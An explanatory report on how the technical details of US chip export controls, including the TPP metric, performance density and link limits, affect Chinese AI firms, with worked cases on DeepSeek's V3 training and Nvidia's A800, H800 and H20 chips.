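# How the details of US chip export controls change their effect on Chinese AI companies

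## How the controls work, and what training, inference and devices need from a chip

An export control is a law that requires a government's permission to sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the advanced chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). China is the main target, and the limits have changed repeatedly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives their purpose as holding back China's military modernisation and its surveillance technology, and names both the development and the deployment of AI models as concerns.

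Chinese companies want these chips for different jobs. Some train large models in data centres, some run finished models for millions of users, and some put small models into phones, cars and robots. These jobs depend on different properties of a chip, so a limit on one property can badly hurt one company and barely affect another. The details of the controls therefore matter, and they are complicated. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but it did simplify the calculations.

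### Listing, licences and the two review policies

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), the Act covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country. An export leaves the United States. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, such as when a distributor in Singapore sends a server on to Shanghai. In a transfer within a country, the item changes hands or is put to a new use without crossing a border.

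The Commerce Control List sets out which goods fall under special controls. Entry 3A090 covers fast chips, including the graphics processing units (GPUs) that made Nvidia the leading supplier of AI hardware and the custom processors that other companies design for AI. Entry 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain a chip from the top class of 3A090, so a seller cannot avoid the controls by shipping the chip inside a server.

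A place on the list means the seller needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, but it does not ban the sale. The seller applies for the licence, and the Chinese customer can only supply information and wait. Some goods also have a licence exception, which is a standing permission to ship without a full application if the seller meets set conditions.

The outcome of an application depends largely on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on stated conditions, with no presumption either way. The policy also affects how many companies apply. When BIS moved one group of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies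 are more likely to apply when they have a better chance of approval. Neither policy guarantees approval or denial, and both can apply to the same chip at once. The January rule offered case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China but kept the presumption of denial for reexports of the same chips.

"China" here also means more than the territory. The chip rules refer to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and they treat Macau the same way. They also apply based on a firm's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, so a data centre firm in Malaysia counts as Chinese under the rules if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing.

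### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California but has no factory to make them. TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), produces most of them. A finished chip could go from Taiwan to Shenzhen without entering the United States, so an ordinary export rule would not cover it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closes this gap with the foreign direct product rule. The version for AI chips, in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has two tests, and an item must meet both. To meet the one for the product, a chip must fall under an entry such as 3A090, and it must also depend on US technology in one of two ways. Either the chip is the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as chip design programs, or it is made in a plant where an essential piece of equipment is such a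 product. Testing equipment counts as essential. Leading foundries rely on American tools, so it is very hard to make an advanced chip that doesn't meet this second condition.

A chip meets the other test, which concerns its destination, if the seller knows it is going to one of the listed countries or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. If a chip meets both tests, it is subject to US export law as if it had been made in the US, and TSMC or a reseller needs a BIS licence to ship it.

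A further clause covers technology that a company headquartered in China has developed for producing a mask (the stencil), a wafer (the silicon disc) or a die (the individual chip). The design files for a fast Chinese chip can therefore themselves fall under US law if they were made with American software. The Entity List names foreign firms to which BIS restricts sales, and separate versions of the rule apply to some of these firms regardless of the chip's speed.

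### Total processing performance

The main yardstick in entry 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A "Mac", or multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of this operation. MacTOPS is the number of Macs, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform each second. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

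Nvidia lists the speed of its H100 data centre chip for 16-bit numbers as 1,979 teraflops (trillions of operations a second). That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which a fixed share of a model's numbers are zero and the chip skips them. The export rules count the speed without sparsity, which is half the listed figure according to a footnote in an H100 data sheet from NVIDIA (2024). Multiplying that speed, about 989 teraflops, by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.

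With 8-bit numbers the H100 is twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the result is again about 15,800. The formula includes bit length so that a chip's rating doesn't depend on which number format the maker chose to advertise. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

TPP is based on a chip's advertised peak performance. It doesn't measure how much of that peak a real program reaches, and it doesn't account for the chip's memory or its links to other chips. Limits on memory or links need separate clauses, which only some versions of the rules have included. One version also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. How much TPP's omissions matter depends on what the buyer wants to do with the chip.

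### Training

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusting them at each step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates the arithmetic required with a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would take about 200 years to do them, and ten thousand would take about a week if they never had to wait for one another.

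In training, engineers divide the data, and often the model too, among many chips, which must exchange results before the next step can start. If the links between the chips are slow, expensive processors sit idle, so these links, called the interconnect, are the second big requirement of training. The interconnect has two tiers. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connects H100s at 900 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Between servers, the chips exchange data over a network that is far slower for each chip. A typical network card carries 50 gigabytes a second each way, or 100 counting both directions.

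Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. It matters less in training because the chip works on many tokens at once, so it can use each parameter many times after reading it.

### Inference

Inference means running a finished model to answer users, and it has two phases. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, describe in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) how the phases place different demands on a chip. In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once. This resembles training, and arithmetic speed is often the limit. In the second phase, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time and must finish each token before starting the next.

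For each of those tokens, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each, which requires reading 140 gigabytes per token. The chip does comparatively little arithmetic on that data. According to *FengHuang* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3 models need roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

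The roofline model, which Patel and Singh use throughout their review, is the standard way to see how this affects a chip. Let P be the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B its memory bandwidth, and I the number of operations the program performs on each byte it reads. The chip's speed is then at most the smaller of P and B × I. These are equal when I is P divided by B, which is about 295 operations a byte for the H100, with its memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second. Decoding for one user at 16 bits takes one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte parameter, or one operation a byte, so the chip runs at about a third of one percent of its peak arithmetic speed. Doubling its memory bandwidth could nearly halve this user's wait, but doubling its TPP would not shorten it.

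Companies that serve many people narrow the gap by batching. If they process a hundred users' requests together, each read of the parameters produces a hundred tokens. But each conversation also has its own cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip must read to produce each new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and reading it helps produce tokens for that conversation only. Patel and Singh conclude that memory bandwidth limits this part of the work however large the batch is.

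This is why data centre chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor, and why developers redesign models to read less. The V3 model from DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, uses a compressed cache that takes up about a seventh as much space per token as the cache in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by the company's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). V3 is also a mixture of experts, which means that it is divided into many sub-networks and only a few of them work on any given token. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active at a time, and the chip has to read only those when it serves a single user.

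The other parameters still have to be kept in memory. *BOOST* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, takes up 670 gigabytes, plus about one more for each user with a long conversation. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model alone takes nine of them. Inference, which used to fit on one chip, now also needs good links between chips.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how good the links between chips must be for inference. Zhao and colleagues calculate the best case for a system that spreads V3's experts over many chips. With 400-gigabit network cards, sending data to the experts and back takes about 121 microseconds. They allow twice that for each of the model's 61 layers, or just under 15 milliseconds a token, which caps output at 67 tokens a second for each user. On one of Nvidia's newer systems, with links 18 times as fast, the cap rises to about 1,200,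 though they stress that nobody has tested the higher figure. Ma and Patterson think delay matters more than bandwidth for inference, because the messages in decoding are small and frequent. If they are right, limiting bandwidth alone would restrict inference less than Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest. Either way, inference has different needs from training, where the volume of data fills the links.

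Training and inference also overlap more than they used to. Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many trial answers, a decoding task, and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Zhao and colleagues call inference speed a critical bottleneck for this kind of training, so a chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can help a company improve its models as well as serve them.

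### Phones, cars and robots

Edge deployment means running a model on the device rather than in a data centre. A car cannot wait for a network connection before it brakes, and phone makers like to keep private data on the phone. The model has to fit on one small, cheap chip that uses little power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, enough to empty a phone battery in about a minute and a half.

Ma and Patterson note that HBM is not an option for phones. In their comparison of memory types, one HBM stack of the newest generation delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second and uses 40 watts, while a module of the low-power memory common in phones delivers 51 gigabytes a second and uses 3 watts. Device makers therefore choose small models and shrink them further by storing each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes. The phone module could deliver all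 of it to the processor at most about 13 times a second, which limits output to about 13 tokens a second, still faster than most people read.

Even if a device could use a data centre chip, it would not gain much from it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, serving one request at a time, as a robot or car would. The H100 reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the L4, a much smaller Nvidia card, reached about 81%. The H100's peak bandwidth is eleven times the L4's, but it moved data less than four times as fast in the tests. The tests used cards in cloud servers, so they are direct evidence about the workload but only indirect evidence about actual cars. Still, a device with only one chip has no use for fast links between chips, and most of a top-end chip's computing power would go unused.

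### The chips side by side

The table lists the three figures for the chips that matter most in the dispute. Each figure covers the whole chip, and the link speed is the total for both directions.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 4,990 | 2.0 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 (80 GB) | 4,990 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 900 |
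| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 3.2 | 784 |
| Nvidia Thor (cars and robots) | 4,100 | 0.27 | – |

The H100 row follows NVIDIA's product page, and the H800's link speed comes from Zhao and colleagues. The H20 figures come from press reports, and the rest are rounded from the makers' published specifications. Sources differ on whether link speed counts one direction or both. For example, the B200's link speed is 1,800 here, but DeepSeek's engineers give it as 900 one way. BIS counts both directions and adds the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server, so its figure for an H100 would be a little above 1,000.

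A chip can be weak in one column and excellent in another, so a rule that limits only one column can leave an excellent chip uncontrolled. The A800 and H800 match the A100 and H100 in every column except links. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but higher memory bandwidth. Thor comes close to the A100 in arithmetic but has about a seventh of its memory bandwidth.

### Four kinds of Chinese firm

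The cloud groups are the biggest buyers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) train their own models and run them in apps with enormous numbers of users. All three, especially Alibaba and Tencent, also rent computing power to other companies. Zhao and colleagues list Alibaba and ByteDance, with Google, xAI and Meta, among the firms that have built clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The cloud groups need chips with every property in the table, but they have the money and foreign subsidiaries to look for them in several places.

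Model start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (the GLM models) depend mainly on the quality of their models and have far less hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they say they installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". A start-up can also rent chips in someone else's data centre and use them over the network without owning or receiving them, which lawyers call remote access. For a start-up that does this, a rule about renting may matter as much as one about sales.

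Makers of phones, cars and robots, such as Xiaomi, BYD and Unitree, form a third group. They put small chips like Thor in their products, by the million in the case of phones, and choose them on price and power use. But a carmaker that develops its own driving software trains it in a data centre, and for that it needs the same big chips as any other company that trains models.

Chip designers are affected differently because they sell processors rather than buy them. Huawei, with its Ascend line, and Cambricon design chips for data centres, while Horizon Robotics designs them for cars. Limits on what Nvidia may sell in China do these companies little harm and may even bring them customers. But they need a foundry that will accept their designs, such as TSMC or its smaller Chinese rival SMIC, and those making data centre chips also need a supply of HBM. The foreign direct product rule is therefore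 the part of the law that restricts them most. Some companies belong to more than one group. Huawei also makes phones and runs a cloud business, and Alibaba has a chip design unit, so the same rule can reduce the computing power available to one division of a company and bring orders to another.

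## October 2022: a limit on link speed, and the chips made to fit under it

BIS issued the first of the chip rules on 7 October 2022, and the entry for AI chips took effect two weeks later. The entry covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling in China by changing just one of the two. It slowed the links between chips and kept the arithmetic speed the same. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on these modified chips.

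### The two-part test

In the rule text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), a chip fell under entry 3A090 if it met both of these conditions:

- bit length × TOPS ≥ 4,800
- transfer rate to and from other chips ≥ 600 GB/s

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. The first figure is the same measure that BIS later called TPP, and a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 teraflops at 16 bits (300 × 16). The transfer rate counts all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, except its connection to "volatile memories", which include HBM. The rule therefore did not limit memory bandwidth.

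Both thresholds sit almost exactly at the level of the A100, Nvidia's best chip before the H100.

| Chip | Bit length × TOPS | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Needs a licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,990 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 528 | No |

The transfer rates include the chip's ordinary connection to the server, which adds 64 GB/s for the A100 and A800 and 128 GB/s for the H100 and H800.

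BIS applied a presumption of denial to chips that met both conditions. Many chips that did not meet both went into a lower tier, entry 3A991, which started at 8 TOPS or 150 GB/s. Sellers needed a licence to send those chips to countries such as Iran and North Korea, but normally not to China.

BIS named military modernisation, surveillance, nuclear weapons and intelligence work as reasons for the rule. Goodwin's *Sweeping New US Export Controls Target China's Semiconductor Industry* (2022), a law firm's summary for clients, describes the aim more broadly, as an effort to "maintain as large a lead as possible".

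A limit on link speed makes some sense for these purposes, because simulating weapons and training large models both require many chips working together. Gaming cards can be very fast but have little use for fast links, so a two-part test does not restrict them. The weakness is that a chip needed a licence only if it met both parts of the test. A chip with links just under 600 GB/s could have any arithmetic speed and still need no licence. BIS seems to have been unsure about the scope, because it asked the public in the same document whether a broader or different control was warranted.

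### The A800, the H800 and the rush to buy them

Nvidia released the A800 in November 2022, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, and the H800 followed in 2023. Zhao and colleagues note that Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations use this arithmetic, but AI models hardly need it, so the slower links were the only real loss for a company like DeepSeek.

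Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023) relays a Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023, for $1 billion, or roughly $10,000 a chip. Together, those chips had a rated arithmetic speed about 15 times that of the cluster that trained V3. The companies ordered another $4 billion of chips for delivery in 2024. Data Center Dynamics reports that they did so because they feared Washington would soon ban the A800 too.

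Nvidia played this down, telling Qian (2023), in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centre equipment and often order many months ahead. That is true, and some of these purchases would have happened without the controls. The amounts are also rough. TechPowerUp, a hardware site, repeated a Chinese media report that ByteDance alone had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia chips by that point in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with $1 billion for four companies, unless the two reports counted different deliveries. But the fear was justified, because in October 2023 BIS replaced the link test, and the A800 and H800 then needed licences as well.

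High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models and is run by DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, had started buying chips much earlier. A business partner quoted by Fortune (2025) remembered Liang talking about building a 10,000-chip cluster without being able to explain what it was for. High-Flyer built up a reserve of 10,000 A100s. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, no other Chinese company outside the tech giants had that many.

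### What a slower link costs

Suppose eight chips in one server train a model of V3's size by splitting every layer among them, a method called tensor parallelism. Each chip calculates part of a layer's result, and all eight must add their parts together before any can start on the next layer.

For a batch of 4,096 tokens, that result is a grid of 4,096 × 7,168 numbers, or about 59 megabytes at 16 bits. To add up the parts in the usual way, each chip has to send about 1.75 times that amount. The chips do this four times per layer, twice on the way forward through the model and twice on the way back, when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. Over V3's 61 layers, each chip sends about 25 gigabytes.

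Exchanging the data for one batch takes about 56 milliseconds on H100s, whose links carry 450 GB/s in each direction, and about 125 milliseconds on H800s, whose links carry 200 GB/s. The arithmetic takes about 285 milliseconds on either chip, at a realistic speed of 400 teraflops. If the chips wait for every exchange, the H100s need about 340 milliseconds for the batch and the H800s about 410, a fifth longer. These figures are idealised, and real links are slower than their rating, but they show the rough size of the slowdown. A company could make up for it by buying about a fifth more chips.

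It could also do the arithmetic and the exchanges at the same time. Let C be the time for the arithmetic and M the time for the exchanges. A chip that does one after the other needs C + M. If it can calculate one batch while it sends the results of another, it needs only the larger of C and M. In the example, M is smaller than C on both chips, so perfect overlap would remove the H800's disadvantage.

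The rule also did not affect the network between servers, which is slower than the links within a server. The network cards run far below 600 GB/s and work as well with an H800 as with an H100.

The link limit hardly matters for inference on a few chips. A model that fits on one chip does not use the links at all. If eight chips share a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, each reads 17.5 gigabytes from its memory for every token, which takes about 5.2 milliseconds. The chips still have to add up their partial results, but for one user they do this for a single token instead of 4,096. Sending the data takes about 23 microseconds per token on H800s and 10 on H100s. The difference is about a quarter of one percent of the time spent reading memory. Each exchange also has a fixed delay of a few microseconds, which faster links don't shorten.

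Large-scale services spread a model over many chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek ran V3 and R1 on H800s, using groups of 32 chips to process prompts and groups of 144 to generate answers. With that many chips, communication speed matters again. But when V3 generates answers, the data for its experts travels directly over the network cards, which the rule did not restrict.

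### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-documented case of a Chinese company training a large model on chips made to fit under the link limit. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s in servers of eight, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. Pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from text, used 2.664 million of those hours and took just under two months.

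DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million for one successful run. The company says this figure excludes earlier research and all the trial runs on designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the rest of the company's chips. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, about 24 times as many as the run used. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged only the 10,000 A100s.

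The main technical problem came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Each expert layer has 256 experts to choose from, spread over 64 chips in eight servers. The model sends every token to eight of these experts and then collects the results. DeepSeek's engineers found that this traffic took about as long as the arithmetic, so without countermeasures the chips would have been idle about half the time.

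Their main solution was to write a scheduling method called DualPipe. It feeds small batches into the model from both ends and pairs them, so that a chip computes on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this can completely hide the time spent on expert traffic. However, the system has to hold two copies of the parameters.

DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. A token whose eight experts sat in eight different servers would have to cross the slow network eight times. V3 therefore picks each token's experts from at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink passes it to the right chips inside, so it makes at most four crossings instead of eight.

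DeepSeek also used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit on the H800, as it is on the H100. Sending data in 8 bits also takes half as long. V3 sends data to the experts in 8 bits but returns it in 16 for accuracy, so total traffic falls by a quarter. Rounding errors can build up with such short numbers and ruin training, so DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the error measure that training tries to reduce stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit arithmetic.

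Each chip still used 20 of its 132 processor blocks to move data instead of calculating. Zhao and colleagues report that the chips reached about 39 to 44% of their peak 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts. Those percentages overstate how fully the chips were used, because much of the work ran in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high.

Only part of this ingenuity was a response to the export controls. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's NVLink was too slow for it. But the traffic that took up half the time was limited mostly by the network between servers, and a cluster of H100s with the same network cards would have had the same bottleneck. Even the slowed NVLink had spare capacity, since it could pass each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without adding delay, and V3 needs only two when a token's eight experts are spread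 over four servers.

### Did the controls fail?

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was about as good as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of 2024. Many people concluded that the controls had failed. A start-up with 2,048 deliberately weakened chips had come close to companies with far more hardware, and the workarounds were now public.

This argument is flawed because DeepSeek did not have to get around a ban. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market and could legally sell it there until October 2023, even though the chip's arithmetic speed was more than three times the threshold. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule had its threshold in the wrong place, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a company cannot buy fast chips.

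A better threshold might not have stopped V3 either. If BIS had dropped the link condition and limited arithmetic alone to 4,800, the best legal chip would have had slightly less than a third of the H800's speed. Pre-training would have taken about six months on 2,048 such chips, or the same two months on about 6,700. That would have been harder, but within reach of a determined company. High-Flyer also had 10,000 A100s, which no rule from 2022 could take back. On paper, they had about one and a half times the 16-bit speed of the V3 cluster. These older chips could not have used V3's 8-bit method, so the run would have been slower and more awkward, but probably still possible.

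V3 was also designed to need less compute for training. Zhao and colleagues put its training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. That design reduces training compute on any chip, and an American company with ten times as many chips can use it too.

The effect of the controls is therefore probably easier to see in the size of the next run and the number of experiments before it. DeepSeek's engineers blamed regulation for the small size of their cluster, and Liang had complained about chip supply in the July 2024 interview, months before V3 came out. He told the interviewer that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also pointed to causes besides hardware. He estimated that the best Chinese developers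 needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, and attributed half of that gap to weaker model designs and training methods and half to less efficient use of data.

According to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors in May 2026 that only a shortage of computing power kept DeepSeek from training larger models, and that the company was still far from the point where extra size stops helping. DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but institutions that had invested in the company told China's National Business Daily that it was genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*). In the version summarised by 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), Liang put DeepSeek's supply at the equivalent of about 20,000 H-class chips, but that version is a machine-made transcript and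 may have some numbers wrong.

Liang thought DeepSeek would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or 200,000 of Huawei's, just to train a model that matched the largest American ones. He was raising money, which gave him a reason to stress how much hardware he lacked. But money was also a problem by then. Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even if it spent 50 billion yuan.

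## October 2023: limits on total performance, and why the H20 stayed good at inference

A year after the first rule, BIS closed the loophole that had let Nvidia sell the H800. The new rule, published on 25 October 2023 and in force from 17 November, limited arithmetic speed regardless of link speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory. Training large models on newly bought legal chips became much more expensive for Chinese companies, but running finished models did not.

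### Two tiers and a density test

The Bureau of Industry and Security sorted data centre chips by TPP and by performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | What the seller needs for China |
|---|---|---|---|
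| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

The first row covered the A800 and H800. BIS had concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training as the ones it already controlled.

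The density test in the second row stops a company from splitting one fast chip into several small ones. If BIS had limited TPP alone, Nvidia could have cut an H100 design into four chips with a TPP of about 3,950 each, all under 4,800, and sold them as a set. Under the density test, all four would still need a licence, because each would have the same density as the whole chip, about 19. Cutting the design into ten would bring the TPP of each piece just under 1,600, where no density limit applies, but the buyer would then need ten packages, each with its own memory, and a way to connect them.

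The lower tier covers chips that a company with enough money could still combine to train large models. Sellers can export these chips under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before the first shipment under a purchase order, and US agencies have 25 days to object. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year. In its guidance, BIS asks for the chip's TPP, its density and a data sheet that shows how the maker markets it. Each notice can name only one end user, and a distributor may not take part.

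BIS also acted on reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries and, everywhere else, to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. It did not restrict renting chips through the cloud, but it asked cloud providers how a restriction might work.

### Chips for other uses

If the maker neither designs nor markets a chip for data centres, entry 3A090 applies only when its TPP is 4,800 or more, whatever its density. The seller can still use the notification procedure for chips at or above that level. The exemption for chips below 4,800 covers many gaming chips and also matters for cars.

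Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, was over the limit. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* predicted that BIS would allow its sale, but each notice could cover only one end user and no distributors, which does not suit a card that shops sell to thousands of gamers. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* describes it as outside the controls.

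### How Nvidia fitted the H20 to the rule

On 9 November 2023, eight days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new data centre chips, the H20, L20 and L2. Each is just below a different threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Result for a data centre chip |
|---|---|---|---|
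| H100, H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| L40 | 2,900 | 4.8 | Lower tier |
| L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Upper tier |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence or notice |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | No licence or notice |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | No licence or notice |

The densities assume that the H20, L20 and L2 use the same silicon as the H100, L40 and L4. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 1% under the limit of 2,400. The L20's density is just below the limit of 3.2, and the L2's TPP is just below 1,600.

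The density test forced Nvidia to use a processor about as large as the H100's to deliver 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance. A chip with a TPP near 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density under 3.2, and the H100's processor measures 814. Going above 2,400 without notice would have required a density under 1.6, and therefore more than 1,500 square millimetres, so the chip would have needed at least two large pieces of silicon.

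The rule did not limit the rest of the chip. Nvidia gave the H20 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second on the H100. Nvidia also restored the full-speed links it had cut back on the H800, because BIS no longer restricted link speed.

The density test was a poor measure of how well a chip runs inference. SemiAnalysis was surprised that the rule blocked the L4, a small, low-power card. The rule required a licence for the L4 but not for the H20, which reads its memory about 13 times as fast.

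BIS had written the thresholds with training in mind. It asked companies for ideas for chips that could work together in groups of up to, for example, 256 but could barely exchange data with anything outside the group. BIS suggested exempting such chips from the controls, although a group of that size would be more than enough to serve a large model.

### The H20 and the H100 compared

When arithmetic is the limit, the H100 is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20 (15,800 divided by 2,368). Pre-training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed. H20s would need about 17.8 million chip-hours if they reached the same share of their peak speed. A cluster of 2,048 H20s would therefore take about a year instead of just under two months. Finishing in two months would require about 13,700 H20s, which would cost around $165 million at $12,000 each,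 a lot for a start-up but affordable for ByteDance or Alibaba.

The real gap could be somewhat smaller, because slower arithmetic leaves more time to exchange data. In V3's training, the traffic between experts took about as long as the arithmetic. If each H20 had the same network card as the chips that trained V3, that traffic would take only about 15% as long as the arithmetic, so it would be easier to do both at once. But a company would have to divide the work among many more chips and deal with more breakdowns.

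But the H20 is faster than the H100 at generating text for one user. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits in either chip's memory. To write each token, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes, which takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 20.9 on an H100. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either, so the H20 is about 1.2 times as fast.

Patel and colleagues likewise say the H20 is more than 20% better than the H100 at running language models. In *Ban the H20*, a guest post on ChinaTalk, Venkat Somala gives a similar figure for peak output and adds that the H20's delay between tokens is 25% lower when it serves few users at once.

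That qualification matters because batching reduces the reading per user but not the arithmetic. The table shows the time for one step, in which every user gets one token. The times are calculated for a chip that runs at its peak speeds and reads and does arithmetic at the same time, and they leave out the users' caches.

| Users served together | H20 (milliseconds) | H100 (milliseconds) | Faster chip |
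|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 20.9 | H20, by 1.2 times |
| 44 | 20.8 | 20.9 | About equal |
| 100 | 47 | 20.9 | H100, by 2.3 times |
| 300 | 142 | 21.2 | H100, by 6.7 times |

With the caches included, the H20 looks better on a single chip. After storing the model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for caches and the H100 has 10. A conversation of 4,000 tokens takes up about 0.66 gigabytes in a model built like Llama 3, so the H20 has room for 39 such conversations and the H100 has room for 15. The H100 would have to handle 44 at once to catch up. In a server where eight chips share one copy of the model, either type has room for hundreds of conversations, and the H100 outperforms the H20 when the server is busy.

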